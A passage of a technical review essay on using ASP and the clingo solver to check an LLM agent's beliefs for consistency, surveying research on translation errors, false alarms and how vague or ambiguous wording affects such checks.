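| check, then a retry with the core | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The simplest version accounted for 32 of the 39 points gained in consistency. This is partly by construction, because "unknown" asserts nothing and so can't conflict with another answer. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would be perfectly consistent. In principle, the simplest version should make every bundle consistent, because it removes each conflict as soon as it appears. The reported figure is lower, perhaps because of translation errors and solver timeouts.

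Salla and colleagues reply that their method didn't work by making models abstain more. They report that "unknown" made up 17% to 19% of answers with and without the solver. This test is relevant, but the numbers are hard to reconcile with the method. In a separate comparison, the check alone raised DeepSeek-R1's share of consistent bundles from 62% to 92%, or 30 more in every 100 bundles. Those 100 bundles contain about 510 answers. If the check only changes conflicting answers to "unknown", it must have changed at least 30 of them, or 6%. The share of "unknown" should then have risen from 18% to about 24%, but the paper reports 19%. For that to happen, other answers would have had to change from "unknown" to something else, and the paper doesn't explain why they would.

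The main comparison gives better evidence that the changes helped. With the check alone, DeepSeek-R1's score on identifying the truly "unknown" cases rose from 0.60 to 0.69, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. Simply replacing good answers with "unknown" should have lowered both.

In the last step of the ablation, the most useful result for belief checking, showing the model which commitments conflicted added 2 points of accuracy and 3 of consistency over a plain retry. This suggests that the search for a core in the city system is worthwhile, though the benefit may be small. I would not put much weight on the 2-point gap, because the test set is a tenth of the benchmark, about 39 case files, and the study reports two baseline accuracies for DeepSeek-R1, 0.80 and 0.68, without explaining the difference.

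An agent also can't fall back on "I don't know" as easily as a model answering questions can. If the food agent replaces "d4 has 40 units of food" with "I don't know how much food d4 has", its beliefs may become consistent, but it still has to decide whether to go there. The change helps only if it leads the agent to find out or plan for both possibilities.

### Formal writing or running the solver?

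The belief text in the city is supposed to suit logical inference. Writing this way might itself improve an agent's reasoning, even if clingo never ran. Gasparro and Ciancarini, in *Operability as Structural Grounding*, tested a version of this idea by having models solve problems in three ways: in ordinary prose, by writing a formal program and working out its result without running it, and by writing a program that a computer then ran.

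One task was to find a path through a maze with locked doors, where the model had to collect the right key before each door. The formal program was a search algorithm in Python. The other task was to schedule jobs on machines before a deadline, with the rules written in ASP and run by clingo. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Task and model | Prose | Program not run | Program run |
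|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71 | 56 | 100 |
| Maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 60 | 100 |
| Scheduling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 13 | 97 |
| Harder maze, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harder maze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

Writing in a formal language without executing the result never raised the share of problems solved. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share seemed to fall on both tasks, although neither difference was statistically significant. The model often wrote a correct search algorithm and then gave a path that the algorithm would not have produced. In scheduling, it tended to leave out part of the rule that a machine can do only one job at a time.

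The two newer models failed in other ways. Gemini 3 Flash solved every maze, but its paths were 30% longer than necessary in prose and 4% longer when it wrote a program without running it, so the formal version helped somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 because it ran out of its 32,000-token budget in all ten trials. In one trial with a larger allowance, it used about 127,000 tokens over 27 minutes, repeatedly saying it would write the search algorithm but never doing so. Its score is therefore little evidence of whether it could have solved the maze with more time.

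The 97% for scheduling also depended on retries with feedback. When clingo ran the program, the model had up to three attempts and saw what had gone wrong, while the other two conditions allowed one attempt and gave no feedback. On the first attempt, 47% of the programs worked, still well above the other conditions' 23% and 13%. Gasparro and Ciancarini argue that retries without feedback would be blind repetition, but they didn't test this. In one trial, the model failed to fix its rules even after three attempts with specific feedback.

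These results make it unlikely that a logic-friendly format alone would help an agent much, at least with older models. The format may have contributed to Llama 3.1 8B's losses in the city. The large gains from running clingo don't carry over to the consistency check, because in the scheduling task clingo found the schedule and the model only had to describe the problem correctly. In the city, clingo can reject the food agent's beliefs, but the model still has to find a better plan.

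A designer could also have clingo search for the best route on the same map, using the stocks and loads that the agent reports. This would probably improve planning more than a consistency check would, but it would also make the agent depend more on its translated beliefs. If the agent wrongly reported that d4 had plenty of food, clingo would return a route that is optimal for the reported stocks but skips d4.

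## How often is the translation into logic wrong?

Clingo checks only the translated program, so a wrong translation can make it reject consistent beliefs or accept contradictory ones. Kostka and Chudziak don't report how accurate their translation step is, so estimates have to come from other kinds of text. In one test on single sentences, models wrote the right formula 72% to 94% of the time when the researchers supplied the vocabulary. In another test, on harder problems, five models' first ASP programs gave the right answer 55% of the time, rising to 78% after revisions.

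A translator can also repair a mistake without mentioning it. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to rewrite a short proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The theorem correctly stated that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but the written proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it even though the written proof was wrong.

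The same could happen in the simulated city. Suppose a food agent in d2 writes that it will go straight to d3, and a translator with access to the map corrects this to a route through d1. Clingo finds no conflict, and the agent still attempts the impossible direct move.

### What a formula needs besides the sentence

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, surveyed work on translation into first-order logic, the standard logic of objects, their properties, "all" and "some". They argue that a formula represents a sentence only relative to three other things:

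- a vocabulary, which lists the names the formula may use
- a labelling, which gives the meaning of each name in ordinary language
- a theory, which contains background axioms, such as that nothing is both a cube and a tetrahedron

The formula itself shows only the vocabulary, and the names in it mean nothing to the solver.

The survey's example is "Every student passed some exam", which has at least three correct formalizations:

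| Formalization, in words | What it can't express |
|---|---|
| For every student there is an exam that the student passed | grades |
| Every student has the single property "passed some exam" | which exam it was, and grades |
| For every student there is an exam in which the student got a sufficient grade | neither of these is a problem |

The sentence alone doesn't show which version is better, but the rest of the text may. If another sentence mentions a particular exam, the second version is useless because it doesn't represent exams.

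An agent's translator must also choose a vocabulary. "The medical agent has supplied d2" could become `supplied(medic,d2)` or `gave(medic,d2,medicine,20)`. If the agent later writes how much medicine d2 received, only the second form includes an amount to compare it with. Brunello and colleagues found no study in their survey that directly evaluates how well models choose a vocabulary, so nobody knows how often this step goes wrong.

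### Two names for one idea

A poor choice of names can hide a contradiction. Suppose the food agent writes "d3 has run out of food" and, a few lines later, "There is no food shortage in d3". A translator that handles one sentence at a time might produce

```
no_food(d3).
-food_shortage(d3).
```

Each line is a reasonable translation of its sentence, but clingo finds an answer set that contains both, because nothing connects the two names. The conflict appears only with a background axiom:

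```
food_shortage(D) :- no_food(D).
```

*NL2LOGIC* (2026) acknowledges that its method, which translates sentences separately, turns "John is the father of Alice" and "John is the parent of Alice" into two unrelated relations. The solver then can't derive the second from the first. *LOGICPO* (2025) reports that models often use different names for the same meaning in successive sentences. The theorem prover then can't connect the premises, and the system answers "uncertain" to questions that have a definite answer.

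A missing connection is more harmful in a consistency check than in question answering. A question-answering system at least reports that it is uncertain, while a consistency check reports that the beliefs are consistent, just as it would for a text without errors.

The opposite mistake causes false alarms. "d2 has a supply of 30 units" and "I will supply d2 with 20 units" might become `supply(d2,30)` and `supply(d2,20)`. If the background rules allow only one value of `supply` per district, clingo reports a conflict between two true statements.

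### From one statement to a whole belief text

*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) measures translation separately from the choice of names. Models were given a sentence together with the vocabulary and its meaning, and a solver tested whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. One test set had 159 sentences from a logic course about scenes with geometric shapes. The other had 1,565 premises from FOLIO, the collection of logic problems that LLM-ARC also used. The table shows the percentage of correct translations, averaged over five runs.

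| Model | Logic course | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85 | 74 |

The FOLIO scores are probably a few points too low because some of the reference formulas are wrong. The researchers examined 302 premises that both OpenAI models failed in every run, and found that the reference was wrong for 93 of them, about 6% of the whole set. Worked examples might also have raised the scores, but the researchers didn't give the models any. They did, however, supply the right vocabulary, which a translator of belief texts may have to invent.

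Even a small error rate matters when a text contains many statements. If each translation is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n translations are right with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, a set of ten beliefs is translated without error about 60% of the time, and a set of twenty about 36% of the time.

| Right per statement | Ten statements all right | Twenty statements all right |
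|---|---|---|
| 72% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 94% | 54% | 29% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

To get every statement right in 90% of twenty-statement texts, a translator would need about 99.5% accuracy per statement.

These figures are probably too pessimistic because they assume that errors are independent. A translator that mistranslates a word once will often mistranslate it throughout the text, so errors cluster and more texts have none. If every text were either entirely right or entirely wrong, 95% of texts would be right whatever their length. An error also doesn't always change clingo's result. If the translator gets the food agent's load wrong, clingo can still detect that the agent's location conflicts with its planned move.

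### How feedback can spoil a sound belief

An agent that has to revise its beliefs because of a translation error may replace a true belief with a false one. Suppose the food agent writes "I had 30 units of food, gave 20 to d2, and have 10 left". A translator that ignores the order of events produces

```
carries(food,30).
carries(food,10).
```

A constraint that allows only one load at a time makes this program inconsistent. The search for an unsatisfiable core correctly returns both facts, and the agent gets a message saying that it has claimed to carry both 30 units and 10. If it deletes the last part of its sentence, the translator may record a load of 30, and the text passes. The agent then plans to deliver food it no longer has. It could instead keep its belief and state the order of events more clearly, but the message gives it no reason to suspect the translation.

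False alarms can easily outnumber real contradictions when real contradictions are rare. In a set of 100 belief texts with ten statements each, five might contain a real contradiction. If 95% of statements are translated correctly, about 38 of the other 95 texts contain a translation error. If a quarter of those 38 texts produce a conflict as a result, clingo rejects nine or ten consistent texts. Even if it also finds all five real contradictions, about two thirds of its rejections are false alarms. At 99% accuracy, the share falls to just under a third. The number of real contradictions and the fraction of errors that produce a conflict are guesses, so this example only illustrates how the share of false alarms depends on translation accuracy.

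Like LLM-ARC, some systems in the survey by Brunello and colleagues instead use such conflicts to correct the translation. A belief check can't assume the translation is wrong, because the text itself may be inconsistent.

### Letting the translator revise its program

LLM+ASP is the system described earlier in which a model judges clingo's output. Ishay and Lee let the model revise its program up to ten times. They gave it a short guide to ASP, but no worked examples of the task and no background rules.

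The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks with 1,000 problems in total, averaged over five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3. One benchmark has two parts, which the table lists separately.

| Problems | Model alone | First ASP program | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large logic grid puzzles | 65.3 | 49.8 | 88.5 |
| Grid puzzles of up to 12 by 12 | 24.2 | 38.0 | 71.3 |
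| Unusual Sudoku variants | 8.4 | 31.6 | 59.8 |
| Planning in a disguised world of blocks | 64.2 | 44.0 | 72.6 |
| Default reasoning, skeptical | 59.0 | 80.7 | 90.5 |
| Default reasoning, credulous | 52.9 | 80.3 | 81.0 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 84.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |
| Average | 51.3 | 54.6 | 78.0 |

Most of the gain came from revision. On average, the first program did only slightly better than the model alone, and on three of the seven rows it did worse. o4-mini gained the most from revision, rising from 36.6% to 82.3%, while DeepSeek V3, the only model that did not reason at length before answering, reached 45.0%.

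What kind of error remains after revision matters for a belief check. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes programs that a solver can't run from programs that run but don't mean what the text means. Ishay and Lee counted the errors in the final programs that the four reasoning models wrote for the grid puzzles and Sudoku variants:

| Error in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
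|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Answer set found, but wrong | 117 | 127 |
| No answer set | 116 | 104 |

Revision nearly eliminated syntax errors, which clingo reports explicitly. The number of programs with no answer set hardly fell, and the number with a wrong answer set rose slightly. Ishay and Lee suggest that some programs with syntax errors also had errors of meaning, which became visible only after the syntax was fixed.

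Each of the last two rows corresponds to a failure of the belief check. If a program is missing a rule, it has too many answer sets, and the check can miss a contradiction. If a program has an extra or overly strict rule, it may have no answer set. Each of these puzzles has a solution, so a model can infer that its program is wrong when there is no answer set. In a belief check, a contradiction in the agent's own beliefs would give the same result, so the agent could not tell from the result alone whether the program was wrong.

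One of the paper's examples shows how a plausible program can be too weak. Six people live in six houses, and each has a different occupation. The model wrote

```
{ works_as(H,O) : house(H) } = 1 :- occupation(O).
```

This assigns every occupation to exactly one house, but it allows a house to have several occupations or none. Clingo returned an answer set in which the person in house 1 was both an architect and a lawyer. The model then added the missing half:

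```
{ works_as(H,O) : occupation(O) } = 1 :- house(H).
```

The model could detect the mistake because the answer set contained something absurd. In a consistency check, a missing rule of this kind gives the result "consistent", so nobody has a reason to inspect the answer set.

The models also accepted wrong outputs as correct. These made up 5.1% of the outputs accepted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.4% for o4-mini, 13.9% for DeepSeek R1 and 37.3% for DeepSeek V3. Asking a model whether its own program is right therefore helps, but the models that make the most translation errors are also the worst at checking for them.

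On the harder grid puzzles, the reasoning models left out constraints more often with a long guide to ASP than with a short one or none. Their programs had missing constraints in 46 cases with no guide, 66 with a 22,000-token guide, and 32 with a guide about an eighth as long. The guides explain the language and contain nothing about the puzzles, so the longer one probably distracted the models from the puzzle text. A designer who wants accurate translations of belief texts should probably keep the translator's prompt short.

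### Familiar languages and default reasoning

Models have seen much less ASP than Python in training, so they might make fewer errors in a more familiar formal language. Ishay and Lee tested this by having the same five models write programs for an SMT solver. The models had no guide to the language in either version.

| Problems | With ASP | With SMT |
|---|---|---|
| Large logic grid puzzles | 75.2 | 84.0 |
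| Grid puzzles of up to 12 by 12 | 56.2 | 72.2 |
| Unusual Sudoku variants | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Planning in a disguised world of blocks | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Default reasoning, skeptical | 92.9 | 35.8 |
| Default reasoning, credulous | 84.3 | 35.0 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 82.1 | 60.1 |

SMT did better on most of the puzzles, but on default reasoning its accuracy was barely above the 33.3% expected from random guessing. On the skeptical problems, it answered "unknown" 94.5% of the time, although that was the correct answer for only about a third of them.

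SMT solvers use ordinary logic, which has no default negation. An expert can reproduce a default such as "a district is supplied unless there is reason to believe it has a shortage" by adding formulas that list every possible reason to believe there is a shortage, but the models did not reliably do this.

The advantage of ASP therefore depends on what agents write. If belief texts contain only locations, loads and planned moves, an SMT solver could check them, and the translations might be slightly more accurate. If agents also write statements like "d2 should still have food unless somebody tells me otherwise", ASP avoids a much larger error.

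### A second model as reviewer

A separate reviewer might catch errors that the translator misses. In *ALM–ASP*, Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues divided the task between two agents, both running on GPT-5. A Modeler writes and runs the ASP program. A Validator then compares the program and its output with the original description. The Validator can run the program but not change it, and it starts with an empty memory each time, so it doesn't see the Modeler's reasoning. The two agents have up to five rounds.

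In their illustration, the task is to colour every point on a map. The Modeler's rule allows at most one colour per point, and clingo finds an answer set, but the rule could leave some points uncoloured. The Validator detects the discrepancy and requests exactly one colour per point.

The researchers chose ten problems that an earlier system, CP-Agent, had needed many attempts on, and ALM–ASP solved all ten. They also compared ALM–ASP with two other systems on problems from three programming contests. One was CP-Agent, which also runs its programs but has no separate reviewer, and the other was GPT-5 writing a program in one attempt. The table shows how many test cases each solved.

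| Contest | One attempt | CP-Agent | ALM–ASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| 2022 | 30 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| 2023 | 5 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

ALM–ASP always did better than a single attempt, but its advantage over CP-Agent was small overall, and CP-Agent did better in 2023. On the ten selected problems, CP-Agent solved nine, and the Validator sent only one program back for another round. Running the program seems to have helped at least as much as having a reviewer. Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues say that the Validator does not guarantee correctness.

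The process took between 4 and 52 minutes for each of the ten problems. Translating belief texts should take far less time because the background rules already exist and most statements are simple facts. But an agent that acts every few seconds couldn't wait for several rounds of review.

### From puzzles to ordinary prose

Puzzle descriptions are unusually easy to translate faithfully because their writers state every rule, avoid loose wording and make sure a solution exists. An agent writes for itself and leaves out whatever seems obvious, so error rates from puzzles may understate those for free belief text. Ishay and Lee say they don't know how well their method would work on ambiguous or open-ended problems. However, a belief like "I am in d2" is much simpler than a clue about six houses, and current models are better than those tested, most of which date from 2025 or earlier.

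Contracts give some idea of the error rate for ordinary prose. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Given a clause and a statement, a model wrote formulas and a program for the SMT solver Z3, which determined whether the clause entailed the statement, contradicted it or did neither. If the program didn't run, the model had three chances to repair it. The final verdict was wrong in 25.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.7% for GPT-OSS-120B, 51.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, 54.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these errors came from programs that still didn't work, which made up 28.7% of Llama's cases but none of Claude's.

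For all five models, the solver missed more contradictions than it wrongly reported. With DeepSeek's translations, for example, it missed a contradiction in 7.7% of all cases and reported a false one in 1%. The paper's breakdown of errors doesn't add up for every model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the imbalance fits the earlier examples, since a translation that loses a connection between two statements makes them look compatible.

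Some translations added claims that were not in the original text. Given a clause about returning materials on request, one model added axioms about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract. In the city, a translator might read "d4 has asked for food" and add a rule that a district asks for food only when it has none. If the agent also writes that d4 has 5 units left, clingo will report a contradiction that depends on a rule the agent never wrote.

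Wang and colleagues also had each model work out the verdict from its formulas as if it were running the solver, Z3. For all five models, these verdicts were more accurate than Z3's (83.0% versus 74.5% for Claude). But the models often gave a definite verdict where Z3 found that the formulas didn't determine one. They seem to have filled gaps in the translation from their own understanding of the text. That can produce a better guess, but it isn't a logical check, so a system has to run the solver rather than accept a model's prediction of its result.

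People found the task difficult too. Two annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples, mostly about whether a clause entailed a statement or left it open. Some of the models' errors are therefore on sentences whose correct translation is disputed.

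## What do vague and ambiguous words do to the check?

Clingo needs a program with an exact meaning, and many ordinary sentences don't have one. When an agent writes "food in d3 is low", even a perfect translator has to add something the agent never wrote, such as the stock level below which food counts as low. That addition can create a contradiction or hide one. Nobody has measured how often this happens with belief texts, so the evidence here comes from logic and from tests of how language models handle loose wording in other tasks.

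### What the translator has to add

Ambiguous wording has two or more separate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Vague wording has one meaning but no sharp boundary. For example, there is no exact height at which a person becomes "tall". A word can be both ambiguous and vague. Even if "harmful" means emotional harm, it may be unclear how much distress counts.

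Underspecified wording leaves out information that the program needs. If Jane has several sisters, "Jane's sister will come to visit" doesn't specify which one is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes call this sentence ambiguous, but "sister" has only one meaning here. A hedge such as "probably" causes another problem, because it expresses how sure the writer is and an ASP fact has no place for that.

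| Belief text | Problem | What the translator must add |
|---|---|---|
| "The medical agent left d2 with 20 units of medicine" | ambiguous | whether the agent took the 20 units away or d2 now has them |
| "Food in d3 is low" | vague | the stock at which "low" begins |
| "I will take food to d4" | underspecified | how much, and on which turn |
| "d4 probably has food" | hedged | whether this is a fact, a default or nothing at all |

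The first sentence could become `carries(medic,20)` or `stock(d2,medicine,20)`. If the agent also writes that the medical agent is carrying nothing, only the first version conflicts with that, so a sensible reader would choose the second. But a translator that always chooses the consistent reading will hide real contradictions whenever a sentence is ambiguous.

The translator can translate the underspecified sentence as `will_supply(d4)`, without an amount, but then Clingo can't check whether the agent has enough food for the trip. If the translator instead assumes that the agent will deliver its whole load of 30 units, a separate plan to leave 20 units in d2 causes a false alarm.

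Hedges can make a perfectly sensible text look contradictory. Suppose the food agent knows that exactly one of d2, d3 and d4 has run out of food, but has no idea which. Each district then has a two-thirds chance of having food, so the agent can reasonably write "d2 probably has food", and the same about d3 and d4. A translator that drops "probably" produces

```
stocked(d2).  stocked(d3).  stocked(d4).
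:- stocked(d2), stocked(d3), stocked(d4).
```

where the constraint expresses that the three districts can't all have food. There is no answer set. Turning "probably" into a default doesn't help by itself:

```
stocked(D) :- district(D), not -stocked(D).
```

The program gives no reason to believe that any particular district is empty, so the default applies to all three and breaks the constraint again. The translator would have to replace the constraint with the rule `-stocked(d2) ; -stocked(d3) ; -stocked(d4).`, where the semicolons mean "or". The program then has three answer sets, each with a different empty district.

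### Enough food, but not for long

Suppose district d3 has 15 units of food and uses 10 per turn. The agent writes "d3 has enough food" and "d3 needs food soon". Both are reasonable, because d3 can cover this turn but will have only 5 units for the next.

A translator might take its cutoffs, 10 and 20, from the simulation's health rule:

```
stock(d3,15).
enough(D)     :- stock(D,N), N >= 10.
needs_soon(D) :- stock(D,N), N < 20.
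:- enough(D), needs_soon(D).
```

The constraint raises a false alarm for any stock from 10 to 19, because such a stock satisfies both rules and leaves clingo with no answer set. This would happen even if the agent had written only "d3 has 15 units", because the rules derive both descriptions from the number. The mistake is easy to make because having enough and needing more sound like opposites.

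Another translator might simply turn the two sentences into separate facts:

```
has_enough_food(d3).
needs_food_soon(d3).
```

This program has an answer set, so the text passes, as it should. But the method would also pass a real conflict, such as "d3 has enough food to last until the final turn" and "d3 will run out of food next turn", because the two names would again be unconnected.

A third translator could drop the constraint and treat each phrase as a claim about the stock. The verdict then depends on the cutoffs:

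| "Has enough" means at least | "Needs food soon" means below | Verdict with 15 units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | consistent |
| 10 | 10 | conflict, because d3 does not need food soon |
| 20 | 20 | conflict, because d3 does not have enough |
| 20 | 10 | conflict, because neither claim is true |

All four versions use thresholds from the simulation's own rules, and only one accepts the agent's text.

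"Soon" is also vague, and the length of time it covers depends on the subject. In *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) studied similar words for the past, such as "just" and "recently". For each of six kinds of event, they asked 100 English speakers to rate how well these words fitted at different distances in time, then fitted a formula to the 16,800 ratings. According to its published parameters, the rating for "just" falls to half the maximum after roughly an hour for brushing one's teeth, two weeks for a birthday and three to four months for a marriage.

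In the city, when a district next to the food agent needs food "soon", that may mean two turns from now. If the district is two moves away, "soon" may mean that the agent has to leave at once. A translator that always uses the same number of turns will sometimes be wrong, and one that adapts to the context has to interpret the plan.

### The sorites paradox as a program

The ancient sorites paradox shows why no cutoff for a vague word seems right. A stock of 0 is clearly low, and we can suppose that a stock of 40, enough for four turns, clearly isn't. It also seems that one extra unit can't turn a low stock into one that isn't low. In ASP:

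```
low(0).
low(N+1) :- low(N), N < 40.
-low(40).
```

The rule derives `low(1)` from `low(0)`, then `low(2)`, and so on up to `low(40)`, which contradicts the last line. So there is no answer set, although each line looks acceptable.

An unsatisfiable core doesn't help much here. If each of the 40 steps has its own switch, the only minimal core contains all 40 steps and both end points. Dropping any single step would restore consistency, but no step looks less plausible than its neighbours.

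A designer who wants to run a logic solver on an agent's prose can't treat vagueness as outside the scope of logic. Philosophers once did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, and so they thought the paradox posed no challenge to logic.

Replacing the rule with a cutoff, such as calling every stock below 20 low and every other stock not low, makes the program consistent, but 19 and 20 units then get opposite descriptions. *Tolerance and degrees of truth* (2022) discusses this sudden change between nearly identical cases, which the philosopher Smith calls the "jolt problem". In the city, a cutoff of 20 has some basis, because a district with 19 units loses health and one with 20 doesn't. But if "low" means "low enough that I should set off now", an agent two moves away might reasonably call 25 units low.

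An agent is unlikely to write the sorites rule in its belief text, but it could easily write a shorter version by accident. Suppose d2 has 30 units, d3 has 24 and d4 has 18, and the agent writes that d2 has about as much as d3, d3 has about as much as d4, and d2 clearly has more than d4. If the translator treats "about as much" as "equal", it follows that d2 and d4 have equal stocks, and clingo reports a conflict between three reasonable statements.

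### Degrees, hidden boundaries and multiple readings

Kenneweg and colleagues summarise the main philosophical accounts of vagueness, which have different implications for a translator. On the epistemic account, "low" has an exact boundary that nobody knows, so one step in the sorites argument is false and a translator's cutoff is a guess at that boundary.

Under supervaluationism, a vague word's boundary can be drawn in many acceptable ways, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. "d3 has enough food and needs food soon" is true on some of these boundaries and false on others, so a single conflict doesn't show that the agent has contradicted itself. *Non-Monotonic S4F Standpoint Logic (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Gorczyca and Strass, 2025) builds a related idea into a logic that covers ASP. In its example, two medical communities attribute the same disorder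 to different causes, one of which calls for hormone therapy while the other rules it out. The logic labels each conclusion with the community that holds it, so the disagreement doesn't become a contradiction.

A third account uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. This can dissolve the sorites paradox, but only if the degrees are combined with a suitable formula. *Applying Answer Set Programming with Fuzzy Membership Functions* (Ferragina, Galati and colleagues, 2026) lists several formulas for the degree to which two statements with degrees x and y are true together. One is max(0, x + y − 1). Suppose "0 units is low" has degree 1 and each step of the argument has degree 0.975. With this formula, "1 unit is low" has a degree of at least 0.975, "2 units is low" at least 0.95, and after 40 steps the guaranteed minimum is 0. So "40 units is low" can be completely false even though every premise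 has a degree of at least 0.975.

Another formula on their list takes the smaller of x and y. With it, the degree drops to 0.975 at the first step and stays there, so a stock of 40 would still count as almost completely low. A designer who uses degrees therefore has to choose both a formula and a curve that assigns a degree to each stock. The curve also depends on context. In one of Ferragina and colleagues' examples, $200 is a medium price for a rich customer and very expensive for a poor one.

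Ordinary ASP has no degrees of truth. *Fuzzy Answer Set Computation via Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2015) gives this as a reason it can't model the vagueness of natural language. According to *Fuzzy Propositional Formulas under the Stable Model Semantics* (2025), plain fuzzy logic can handle degrees but not defaults. Extended versions of ASP can handle both. But a system that has to accept or reject a belief text must still turn a degree into yes or no. Ferragina and colleagues do this with a fixed cutoff, so nearly identical cases can again get opposite answers.

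People don't always treat borderline cases as consistently as a solver would. *A Quantum Probability Explanation in Fock Space for Borderline Contradictions* (2013) analyses an experiment by Alxatib and Pelletier in which 76 people judged statements about people's heights. Some accepted "tall and not tall" for borderline heights, though they were more willing to accept "neither tall nor not tall". An agent that learned English from human text might describe a stock the same way. Clingo would reject `low(d3)` together with `-low(d3)`. It would accept a program with neither, but leaving both out would mean the agent has no opinion, not that it believes d3 is a borderline case.

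### Do models notice loose wording?

A translator that recognised vague and ambiguous sentences could at least flag them. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on requirements for machines such as cars and robots. Engineers translate these requirements into a logic of measured values over time. The paper's "vagueness" also covers underspecification, meaning missing information.

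For the test set, GPT-4o rewrote clear requirements to make them vague or ambiguous. For example, it could change "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high", or replace the name of a signal with "it". Different models and three computer science students with some training in the logic then tried to recognise the altered versions. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Vagueness | Ambiguity |
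|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.8 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.1 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 63.4 | 54.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.1 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 | 51.2 |
| Students | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| Detectors trained for the task | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The ambiguity task was a yes-or-no question, so the general models' scores were about what random guessing would get on a balanced test. The students did much better, but they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

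The trained detectors may owe some of their impressive results to recognising GPT-4o's edits, because they learned from requirements that it had spoiled in the same way. They would probably do worse on belief texts. The general models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may detect more. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a translator will detect when a sentence has two meanings.

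If a model doesn't realise that a word has two meanings, it will pick one without mentioning the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse". Their paper is conceptual and gives examples, but doesn't measure how often this happens. In one example from 2023, a new law prohibited school library books containing "sex acts", and an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find them. The Bible is a borderline case because some passages allude to sex, but a yes-or-no answer hides this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that training models to appear helpful and confident may make them more likely to choose a clear category.

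The format of a belief check adds to this pressure, because a translator asked for one ordinary ASP program has to choose one reading, however uncertain it is. The agent then gets a message about what it supposedly wrote, with no sign that there was a second reading. If the agent meant the second one, the message will seem to criticize a claim the agent never made.

### Which numbers do models choose?

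Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, shows how one model turns vague words into exact numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set the percentage of working time. Tabach tested ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and ran each version 30 times. In a second condition, the instruction also stated the current percentage. The experiment had 6,620 runs in total.

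Without the current percentage, the ten words produced only five different median values. These are the medians for some of them when the model ran with as little randomness as possible:

| Word | Share of time the model set |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

"Moderately more" led to less time than "slightly more". Tabach suggests the model may have read "moderately" as a call for restraint. The model might also default to 50% for any request for more, which wasn't tested because every version included an intensity word.

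When the model knew the current percentage, that number usually mattered more than the word. At a current share of 75%, the median result was 80% for all ten words. At 89%, the model made no change in any of the 30 runs with "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", while "drastically" usually raised the share to about 91%. This is partly sensible, since 89% leaves little room for a large increase. But when Tabach asked for exact numbers, the model set them correctly every time.

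This experiment tested actions rather than translation, covered one model, and had no human comparison. People might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same. But if a translator behaves like this, and an agent writes "slightly low" about one district and "somewhat low" about another, the translation may erase an intended difference. The cutoff for "low" could also change from turn to turn with the rest of the text, so a new belief could conflict with a stored one even though the agent used the word consistently. Even with randomness at its minimum, four of the ten words produced more than one value, so an unchanged belief text might pass the check once and fail the next time.

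Hedges probably have similar problems. Tabach cites surveys in which people roughly agreed on how to rank words like "likely" and "probable" but gave them widely varying numbers. Tabach also cites a study in which language models' numbers tended to differ from people's.

### Neither true nor false

Some sentences are neither true nor false even when all the facts are known. Suppose districts d2 and d3 have food and district d4 has none. "The districts have food" isn't true, because of d4. "The districts don't have food" isn't true either, because of d2 and d3. By contrast, "all the districts have food" is false.

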